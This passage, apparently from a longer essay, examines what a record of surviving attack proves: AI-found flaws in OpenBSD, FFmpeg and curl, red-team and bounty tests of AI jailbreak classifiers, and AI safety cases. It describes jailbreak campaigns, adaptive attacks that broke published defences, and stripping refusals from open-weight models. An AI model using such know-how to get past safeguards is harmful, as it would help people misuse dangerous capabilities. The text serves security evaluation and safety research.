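In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, in OpenBSD, was 27 and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It dates from about 1999, so it was in the code for nearly the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied. OpenBSD's developers had carried out a thorough security audit shortly before 1999 and had kept removing flaws ever since.

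Anthropic also reported a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it. The flaw dates from about 2010, so it also survived the fuzzing that led to Google's thousand fixes. After Google and Anthropic had both searched the code intensively, the security company depthfirst used its own AI agent to find 21 more flaws in FFmpeg, several of them 15 to 20 years old.

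| Software | What the search found | Earlier scrutiny | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | A 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings | Security audits and decades of careful maintenance | Under $20,000 |
| FFmpeg | A 16-year-old flaw, among others | Large-scale fuzzing | About $10,000 |
| FFmpeg, later search | 21 flaws, several of them 15 to 20 years old | The same fuzzing, plus Google's and Anthropic's searches | About $1,000 |

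The five million test runs never triggered the flaw, which implies, by the rule of three and with 95 percent confidence, that a test of that kind triggers it less than about six times in ten million. That conclusion still holds, but running a line of code tests it only with the values it happens to receive. A line that divides by a number works until the number is zero. A fuzzer might never produce a zero there, while someone who reads the line sees the problem at once and can trigger it at will.

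These flaws were hard for a fuzzer to find, but it is less clear that they were hard for people. A good specialist might have found the OpenBSD flaw if anyone had paid for $20,000 worth of their time, and HAWK's weakness was a similar case. The distinction makes little difference to the buyer, because the OpenBSD flaw went unreported for 27 years and then became cheap to find.

### curl in May 2026

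Another old program did much better at first. curl transfers data over the internet and has more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, agreed to let someone with access to Mythos scan its code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that he expected a long list and got five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours' work, his security team agreed with only one, a low-severity flaw. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the fuss about Mythos had been mostly marketing.

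By the time Mythos examined curl, other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred repairs over the previous eight to ten months, of which probably a dozen or more fixed vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that the first tools had easier bugs to find. In effect, attackers of roughly the new strength had already re-tested curl several times. As in the earlier calculation, one or two such re-tests can count for more than decades of weaker scrutiny.

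curl is also small. It has 176,000 lines of code, while the 1998 version of OpenBSD in Ozment and Schechter's study had ten million, so the same amount of searching covers curl far more thoroughly. Its developers have rewritten a typical line about four times, and they have built in limits that prevent whole classes of common mistakes. Such limits are the kind of evidence that holds up best after a jump, because they make some flaws impossible for anybody to exploit.

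Another possible explanation is that the search was not very thorough. This was a first scan, whereas the OpenBSD search took a thousand runs. The report began by noting that curl was among the most fuzzed and audited programs of its kind, and that finding anything in its most heavily used parts was unlikely. The scan found nothing there. Claude had at first dismissed AES for much the same reason. The report does not show whether curl's reputation made the search of those parts less thorough.

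### How well did curl's record hold?

In May, curl had 188 published vulnerabilities, found over almost thirty years. The June release fixed 18 more, a record at the time. The September release fixed nine and the October release fixed 24, bringing the total to 239, according to Stenberg's release notes, *curl 8.23.0* (2026).

These figures give a rough estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that the May scan found. Developers repaired 51 in the following five months, including the one Mythos found. If all of them were already in the code in May, the scan found one in 51, or 2 percent. Some must have been introduced later, but even if half were, the scan found only about 4 percent of those present. A buyer who thought there was a 30 percent chance that curl had a particular flaw should have lowered that estimate only to 29 percent after a scan with a 4 percent detection rate did not find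 it.

Most of the 51 were minor, but Stenberg brought the October release forward because of one that his team rated high. That is the second most serious of their four levels, and they had used it only twice since 2021. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, explains that an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code on a victim's machine, though only after "a long series of bad luck" for the victim. According to Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026), it affected every version from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0. Version 8.12.0 came out in February 2025, so the flaw was in the code that Mythos scanned in May. It was a memory-handling error, and the May scan had found no vulnerabilities of that type.

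The flaw was less than two years old, although the program is nearly thirty. A cipher's record applies only to the exact cipher that people attacked, but the October release of curl alone contained 476 sets of changes, and nobody had spent decades attacking those. A program described as having survived since the 1990s may therefore contain much newer code. The new searchers also found flaws in old code. AISLE (2026), a company that searches code with AI, reported that the June repairs included the oldest security flaw ever reported in curl.

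### Do repeated AI searches find less?

On 24 August 2026, Stenberg wrote on social media that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. A third AI tool had also found nothing new. Three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and it must have seemed that few others were left to find in curl.

AISLE then ran its own system on the same code and sent in 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that the curl team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Fort works for AISLE and the article is an advertisement, but Stenberg had published the empty results before AISLE began, and the curl team decided which reports were real. The episode clearly shows that code can still contain vulnerabilities after one tester stops finding them. Fort took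 the low severity of the six flaws as a sign of curl's maturity, but a serious one became public six weeks later.

The autumn figures show no clear trend. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credited AISLE with 35 vulnerabilities over about a year, more than anyone else had ever found in curl. In the days before 24 October, the curl team was receiving about ten new reports a day and had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for repair. On 5 November, an Anthropic scanning service, which does not officially disclose the model it uses, reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the proposed repair would have created the vulnerability it described.

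Two changes at curl make the counts hard to compare over time. The developers refused all vulnerability reports in July, which may partly explain why the September release fixed only nine vulnerabilities. In the autumn they also adopted a stricter standard for calling a bug a vulnerability. About 80 percent of the November findings were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent of vulnerability reports earlier in the year, and the stricter standard probably explains some of the difference. Tired maintainers could therefore lower the count of confirmed vulnerabilities as easily as cleaner code could.

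A tool that searches the same code again tends to find less, as Böhme's method would predict. Mythos went from one confirmed vulnerability in May to nothing new in August. A different tool, or the same model with different instructions, often finds more, which is consistent with the 21 additional flaws found in FFmpeg. Stenberg predicted in May that the tools would improve and that researchers would find new ways to prompt the existing ones. He also noted that AI had not yet reported a new *kind* of flaw in curl, only more examples of familiar kinds. If that continues, developers can use the list of known kinds to decide what to design out of their programs, which should also help against future searchers.

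A buyer who wants to know whether a program has few bugs left should therefore look at what capable teams found when they first searched it. In the autumn of 2026, teams new to curl were still finding bugs in it. If three or four independent teams in a row found only trivial bugs, that would be much better evidence that few remain than one team's fiftieth scan that found nothing.

### Searches that found nothing

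News reports about old flaws, such as the 27-year-old one a model found in OpenBSD, seldom include how many other old programs the model searched without success or how much work those searches took. The 2026 findings therefore show that carefully maintained old software can contain serious flaws, but not how often it does.

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $50, but Anthropic cautions against quoting that as the price of the discovery, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed. If exactly one run in a thousand found the flaw, then a single run has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding a flaw like it, and a run that finds nothing is almost no evidence that such flaws are absent. Reaching a 90 percent chance would take about 2,300 runs. These estimates rest on one success, so the true chance per run could easily be several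 times higher or lower. A run aimed at the right part of the system would also do far better than one aimed elsewhere.

After Anthropic's announcement, other researchers gave much smaller models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws, and took the results as a sign that finding such flaws doesn't require an exceptional model. Critics objected that the small models had been pointed to code already known to contain flaws. A fair comparison, they argued, would have the models search the entire system and would count how often they reported flaws that weren't there. Both objections seem right. A model that calls every function suspicious will flag all the flawed ones, but its reports won't help anyone tell which functions those are.

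Counting flaws per line of code doesn't solve the problem. curl's 51 vulnerabilities in five months come to about 0.3 per thousand lines. Ozment and Schechter's figure for OpenBSD was 0.0066 per thousand lines over seven and a half years, less than a fortieth of curl's. People searched curl much harder and with better tools, and the two projects counted different things as vulnerabilities, so the gap doesn't mean that curl's programmers are forty times as careless.

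Even for a project as open as curl, the total number of searches for vulnerabilities is unknown. Stenberg writes that countless people and AI systems probe the code every day, and that he cannot say how many or who they are. Most presumably find nothing and never mention it. Anthropic's scanning service and others like it could fairly easily supply some of the missing information by publishing how many programs they scan, how much computing they use on each and how many scans find nothing. Stenberg's post of 24 August took only a few lines to record three unsuccessful searches by named tools on a known date.

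## Claims that AI models resist jailbreaks

curl's developers can look back on almost thirty years of reported flaws. The safeguards that keep AI models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks have records of months, because developers keep replacing both the models and the safeguards. When a company announces that nobody has jailbroken its model, it is usually describing one version, which a few hundred people attacked for a few weeks.

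### Image classifiers from 2013 to 2020

Researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Around 2013 they discovered that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. They then published many defences, often with measurements showing that the defended classifier still labelled most altered pictures correctly.

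In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the particular defence. Seven of the nine relied on the same effect, which made standard attack programs fail without correcting the classifier's mistakes. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly before the conference took place. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences and got past all of them, although the designers had tried their own adaptive attacks.

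Counting the partial failure, 20 of the 22 defences failed. By the rule of succession, the next published defence would have had about an 88 percent chance of failing too. All 22 had done well in their designers' own tests, so those tests were almost worthless as evidence. One of the two survivors, a method from MIT that trains the classifier on altered pictures, deserved much more trust because it withstood people who had just broken seven other defences.

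In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences for language models and got past all of them, most more than 90 percent of the time. The original tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues blamed those tests, many of which reused fixed lists of old jailbreaks and so could only show whether a defence stopped earlier attackers. They thought testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

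### The first test of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have one of the best-documented records against jailbreaks. They are smaller AI models that read a user's questions and the main model's answers, and block what looks like help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and forbid.

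*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test, a private bug bounty in which outsiders could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively took part. Each participant received ten forbidden questions and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get the guarded model to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded one. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained one. Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, though the figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400.

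The lack of a successful jailbreak depended on that definition of success. Nine reports got adequate answers to more than six of the ten questions, and Willison was disappointed that the challenge did not count partial jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues defended the stricter target, arguing that a person without training needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. That seems right for a novice, but a trained chemist may need help with only one step. Anthropic has used a looser definition elsewhere, which requires a universal jailbreak to work on "the majority of questions" in a field. The nine reports would meet that definition by a simple count, although Sharma and colleagues thought many of the high scores reflected weaknesses in the grading more than useful answers.

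They also excluded one report that at first looked like a full success, because the fault turned out to be in the software around the classifiers. This was fair if the aim was to judge the classifiers, but an attacker could still have used that fault, just as Schneier's art thieves could get in by sawing through a wall.

The total of 4,700 hours is about two and a half years of full-time work, but only 26 hours per active participant. In later tests of the same design, people who found universal jailbreaks needed 27 hours on average. Many participants in the first test may therefore have stopped at about the point where others later began to succeed. The test was decent evidence about people who would work on the problem for a few evenings for a chance at $15,000, but much weaker evidence about anyone who would work on it for months.

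The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. Its successor raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 183 participants had never attacked it. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, or about 440 attempts.

### The public challenge of February 2025

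On 3 February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its jailbreak defence that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week trying to get answers to eight questions, one per level. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

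If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it could have announced that hundreds of people had failed to break the system. The break also should not have surprised anyone who relied on the private test. The formula for failure-free software gives a system that has survived 4,700 hours only about a 56 percent chance of surviving another 3,700, even if neither the system nor the attackers change.

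Anthropic's challenge differed from a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers all week, though in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers. It concluded that both conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack.

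### Later versions

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report testing four versions, again with eight questions. They call a jailbreak high-risk if it gets adequate answers to more than five of them.

| Version | Queries in the test | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The early 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
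| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreaks for the third version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anyone who saw only the bounty result would not have known whether the third version could withstand attackers of that strength.

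Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* emphasises that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version after an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. The test was too small for that result to show much. Attackers found a universal jailbreak for the early 2025 design about once in 174,000 queries. At that rate, they would have found none in the production version's 198,000-query test about 32 percent of the time, so the result favours an unbreakable version over one no better than the old design by a Bayes factor of only about 3. The discovery of only one high-risk jailbreak is slightly better evidence of progress, since the old design would have done as well only about 12 percent of the time.

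The production version's design is another reason to expect an improvement. It combines a classifier that reads the text with a check on the main model's internal activity, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes these two make are more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers. It also refuses only 0.05 percent of traffic, so its record, unlike the prototype's, comes from a system that people can use.

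### Fable 5 and the meaning of a serious jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block, among other things, help with cyberattacks. XOOMAR, on the developers' site DEV Community, reports that an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July.

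Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because several weaker models could do the same things, and adds that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. This claim is compatible with the government's alarm, since Fable 5 still had a clean record if only universal jailbreaks counted, but under a broader definition the record had lasted three days at most.

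Anthropic then trained a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and that, according to Anthropic, government testers called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against an attacker who changed the technique in response.

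A draft scale that Anthropic published soon afterwards rates a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools available at the time. In its example, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to decide which reports to handle first, but a model's record of serious jailbreaks can then improve simply because other models have caught up with it.

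The system also changed after its launch tests. *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. The same month, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A classifier that is off blocks nothing, however well it does in a test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the newest version on 9 November. It has biology and cyber safeguards too, but the tests from last spring are evidence about its predecessor.

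### The UK institute's effort figures

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks AI companies' models with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records universal jailbreaks for every system the institute tested. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, said in December 2025 that "we still have jailbroken every model we've tried to test" (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Because its experts have always succeeded so far, the institute reports how long they needed.

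The experts needed ten minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak for one model and apply it to questions about biological weapons. For a model released six months later, they had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. Davies also described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biological questions but only about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took between about half an hour and five hours to jailbreak.

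In a public competition, more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Differences in their scores on a science test accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance. Davies attributed improved resistance mostly to companies' investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers. A buyer therefore can't assume that next year's model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

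### Effort to first success

Reporting that testers took seven hours to break a model's safeguards is more useful than reporting that nobody has broken them yet, even though the safeguards failed. A clean record shows only that a break takes more effort than the testers made, not how much more. The time to first success can be compared with that of an earlier model, or with the time an attacker could devote. It also shows that the testers were good enough to find a flaw, which a clean record leaves uncertain.

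The time to one success is still only a rough measure of how hard a model is to jailbreak. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady but unknown rate, a single success after seven hours is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between ten minutes for the first model and seven hours for the second is harder to explain by luck. If the two models had been equally hard to break, the second would have taken at least forty times as long as the first only about 2 percent of the time. Davies called hours "a pretty rough metric". First-success times from several independent teams would give a much more precise estimate.

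The figure also measures the effort needed to discover a jailbreak, and using one that somebody else has discovered can take almost none. The ten-minute case was quick because the jailbreak was already public.

### Human hours and AI hours

Hours of human effort are a poor guide to what an AI attacker would need. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once, and together they could put in the 4,700 hours of the first private test in an afternoon. But as with a hundred reviews by one model, those hours would probably be worth far less than the work of 183 different people.

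Whether people or programs are the stronger attackers has also varied by problem. Nasr and colleagues recall that programs that needed little computing power broke image classifier defences far more effectively than any person could. As of October 2025, human experts still routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. By June 2026, Franco (2026) had concluded from an automated campaign of hundreds of thousands of attempts that sustained automated attacks could still reliably break even the best-tested models.

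In the test of the production classifiers, the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on whether effort is measured in hours or queries. Participants found one high-risk jailbreak in 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries. If their time was worth $100 an hour (an invented figure), the search cost about $170,000. If an AI attacker needed the same number of queries and paid two cents for each, it would cost about $4,000. Which estimate is closer depends on how much the participants' success came from skill rather than the number of attempts, which the published totals don't show. Testers could help by reporting queries and money as well as hours, and by testing the same safeguard separately with people and AI models.

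### Higher costs and frequent updates

Anthropic accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It argues that classifiers make a successful jailbreak very difficult to produce, that other layers of defence limit the damage, and that it can keep updating the classifiers as it learns of new techniques. The UK institute similarly argues that if strong safeguards hold back a dangerous capability for a year or two, defenders can use that time to prepare. It calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

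A safeguard can still be useful after somebody has broken it. Many people who would misuse a model will give up after an hour, so raising the expert work needed for a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours probably stops most of them. But this fortyfold increase is a small security margin, a little over five bits in cryptographers' terms, and AI would cancel it by cutting the effort of finding jailbreaks by the same factor. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders had made progress.

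Updating helps only if the company learns of a jailbreak and can repair it without blocking too many legitimate requests. Anthropic's repair in June made Fable 5 refuse harmless programming work more often, and the company notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) described a security researcher's allegation that a jailbreak reported in July still worked and that the company was not answering emails about it. Even if a repair is quick, attackers keep what they have already learned from the model.

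Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot rely on updates because they cannot repair downloaded copies. Anyone can download the weights, switch off the separate classifiers and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals.

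## Safety cases for AI models

A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from test results, such as "seven hours to the first success" in a jailbreak test, to a decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain one from the start of a system's development until they take the system out of service.

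AI developers' safety cases depend heavily on evidence that testers tried and failed to defeat a model's safeguards or get it to do something dangerous.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could build a safety case about cyberattacks. The case's main claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". That claim is too broad to test, so the developer splits it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test score, to support it.

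The arguments in a safety case connect broad claims to narrower ones. Some divide a claim into parts, for example by arguing that a model poses no cyber risk if it poses none through each of several kinds of attack. Others replace a claim with a similar one, for example by arguing that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities if it fails a set of tests of that skill. Each argument needs a further claim to justify it, such as that the list of attacks is complete or that the tests resemble real work.

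In a safety case, testers' failed attempts to get a model to help with an attack stand in for attempts by criminals. The failures show only that the testers could not do it. To conclude that criminals could not either, the developer has to assume that the testers were at least as good at it as the criminals.

A defeater is a reason why the argument in a safety case might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. A jump in attacker strength is normally an undercutting defeater at first, because passing the old tests is no longer a good reason to think the model safe, though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

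### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues considered this the simplest kind of argument, and developers mostly relied on it in 2024.

The template separates conventional cyberattacks from new kinds that nobody can yet describe. Testing covers only the conventional ones. The developer promises to watch for new kinds, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency.

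For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the combinations that require the least capability from the model, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

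The developer then chooses test tasks, usually puzzles in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. To interpret the scores, the developer needs to know how well people of different skill levels do on the same puzzles with only internet search for help. The model passes if it cannot raise a non-expert to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice".

A low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could. This work is called elicitation and includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, training it further and connecting it to software that lets it work through many steps. The premise that elicitation was adequate determines how strong an attacker the safety case covers. In the survival formula, this premise means that the detection probability is close to one for the kind of attacker named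 in the case.

The amount of elicitation needed depends on that attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to continue until they reach diminishing returns and, ideally, no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement. Since people keep discovering new approaches, a model that met this standard in March may not meet it in September. Goemans and colleagues also list two defeaters that could already apply on the day of the test. Some people who find better techniques will keep them secret, and a government may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities.

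Better elicitation makes the premise false even if the model hasn't changed. The old scores are still accurate, but they measure what the model could do with the tools of the time. An ability that only later techniques can bring out is like a deep flaw in a cipher.

A record of surviving attack also loses value when attempts become cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes a certain attack once in 500 tries on average. Testers who can afford 100 tries will see no success about 82 percent of the time and may well report that the model cannot complete the attack. If the price falls until a criminal can afford 1,000 tries, he has about an 86 percent chance of at least one success.

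When a stronger model becomes available, an attacker can also use it to plan the work and write prompts for the older model that was tested. With this help, the non-expert attacker assumed in the safety case is effectively no longer a non-expert. But an attacker with the stronger model may have little use for the older one, so the older model may add little risk even though its safety case has failed.

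Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the pass mark low enough that a model somewhat more capable than its test score indicates would still not be dangerous. This is a security margin, and as with ciphers, nobody can calculate how large it needs to be.

In August 2026 OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument for Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below. It reached its conclusion about Astra within days of the relevant tests, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security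 rules. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold.

The earlier ratings concerned weaker models, so Astra's results did not prove them wrong. OpenAI applied the right burden of proof for an inability argument by acting when it could not rule the ability out. It spent the next three and a half weeks establishing whether Astra had it. Anthropic (2026) had described a similar difficulty in February, in its log of changes to its safety policy. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling out that level of ability with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

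### Arguing that the safeguards are good enough

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep people from using that ability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical AI assistant. In this example, the developer must show that the assistant's contribution to expected harm stays below a chosen threshold.

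Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a person attempting the harm would need to know. A red team, a group paid by a system's owner to attack it, then tries to get the guarded assistant to answer them. The developer records how many answers each member obtains and how long that takes. When a member is caught, the developer adds the time a ban would have taken instead of closing the account. It estimates that time with the help of a separate team that tries to get around the bans. The developer then draws a curve for each member that relates effort to answers.

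Clymer and colleagues then estimate how many people this effort would deter. Someone who needs r answers and would get Q a day from an unguarded assistant would take r/Q days. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, for a total of r/Q + E(r). To estimate the yearly risk, the developer multiplies the number of attempts per year by the damage from a successful attempt and by the chance of success, averaged over how long people are willing to continue. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had the assistant.

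An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive a safety case is to attacker strength. A person needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Everyone who obtains all 100 has the same chance of success, so the risk depends only on how many people keep going long enough to get them.

| | Evasion time per answer | Total time | Share who keep going that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | None | 20 days | 30% |
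| Safeguards as tested | Half a day | 70 days | 3% |
| After evasion becomes ten times cheaper | A twentieth of a day | 25 days | 24% |

As tested, the safeguards stop nine in ten people who would otherwise have finished. After the jump in attacker strength, they stop one in five, although nobody has weakened them. A universal jailbreak is at least as damaging, because an attacker who has one needs to find a way past the safeguards only once instead of 100 times.

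Clymer and colleagues explicitly assume that members of the red team are more competent on average than individual "novices" and have competitive resources and good incentives. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. To support this assumption, the developer hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large sums for success and excludes anyone with another motive, such as shares in the company. It also avoids training the safeguards on the red team's attempts, except through routine repairs, because otherwise the team's failure might mean only that the safeguards had adapted to its habits.

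Cheaper attempts could defeat the argument by bringing the cost of a jailbreak under the $30,000 limit. By the earlier rough estimates for Anthropic's production classifiers, a novice could not afford the $170,000 of human labour needed to find a high-risk jailbreak but could easily afford $4,000 of AI queries. If a stronger model does the attacking, the premise about competence also fails, because a novice using that model may be better at finding jailbreaks than a skilled person working alone.

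The developer can restore the premise by giving the red team the same tools as attackers, and much of the case is designed to keep the premise up to date. The red team continues to work after release, searches the internet for new methods and has money to buy jailbreaks. The developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay, so a falling price is a warning that attackers are getting stronger. This should work reasonably well against novices, who mostly use methods that others have published or sold. It would work much less well against a government with secret methods, which is outside the scope of the case.

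A safety case must also allow for a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appears without warning and that the developer cannot fix. The simulated novices needed months to complete an attempt, so the risk took three months to rise above the threshold. A developer that restricts access within a month of noticing the problem would therefore have up to two months to notice it. Stronger attackers might leave less time, since a novice with help from other AI systems might work faster. Clymer and colleagues accept that taking a month to respond would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave that problem open.

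### How confident can anyone be in the whole argument?

Most safety cases state their main claim as simply true or false, but a reader needs to know how likely it is to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to estimate this likelihood for part of the cyber template. They used *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Its users build the strongest argument they can, search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and decide explicitly whether to accept the doubts that remain.

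Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95 percent confidence in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to 4.9 percent. Adding the doubts gives a safe minimum for confidence even when they are related. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives almost the same answer here but requires the components to be independent.

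Some components have probabilities far below 99.3 percent. One claim in the fragment is that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day. Barrett and colleagues thought the defeater against this claim was quite likely to hold, because attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability undetected for long periods. For illustration, they gave the claim a probability of 60 percent and two related claims 90 and 80 percent. The product of the three is 43 percent.

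A jump in attacker strength can reduce confidence in several components of a safety case at once. Suppose a developer is 99.3 percent confident in each of seven components, three of which depend on what attackers can do. If news of a jump lowers those three to 90 percent each, confidence in the conclusion drops from 95 percent to about 70 percent, even though the developer has learned nothing new about its own model.

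Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to estimate the probabilities. They assigned various expert roles to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and had them revise their forecasts over several rounds. The resulting forecasts gave a 73 percent chance that attackers' superior data undermines the tests and a 62 percent chance that testers cannot see all the improvements others make to models. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because copies of one model probably share its mistakes. The method was better calibrated than a human forecasting site on 100 questions about world events, but none of those questions concerned a safety case. Barrett and colleagues expected that further work on the template would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

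*Assurance 2.0* can be used without reliable numerical estimates. When investigators confirm a defeater (a reason to doubt a claim), or cannot settle whether it holds, they mark the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. This seems the right way to treat an old test after attackers become much stronger, because the developer can admit that the conclusion currently lacks support without first estimating how much evidence the test still provides.

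*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a cruder measure, the share of known defeaters that the developer has resolved. A score of eight out of eight might become eight out of eleven after a jump in attackers' abilities reveals three more defeaters. Trivial and fatal defeaters count equally, but the score at least falls when attackers improve.

Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a category of "contextual doubt" to the method, for outside developments that a developer cannot control. Their checklist of defeaters includes attackers with undisclosed AI tools. They also point out a difficulty with relying on monitoring to catch unforeseen attacks. To decide whether imperfect monitoring is acceptable, the developer has to estimate the harm from attacks it might miss, but can say little about the harm from attacks no one has imagined.

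### Safety cases that change with the evidence

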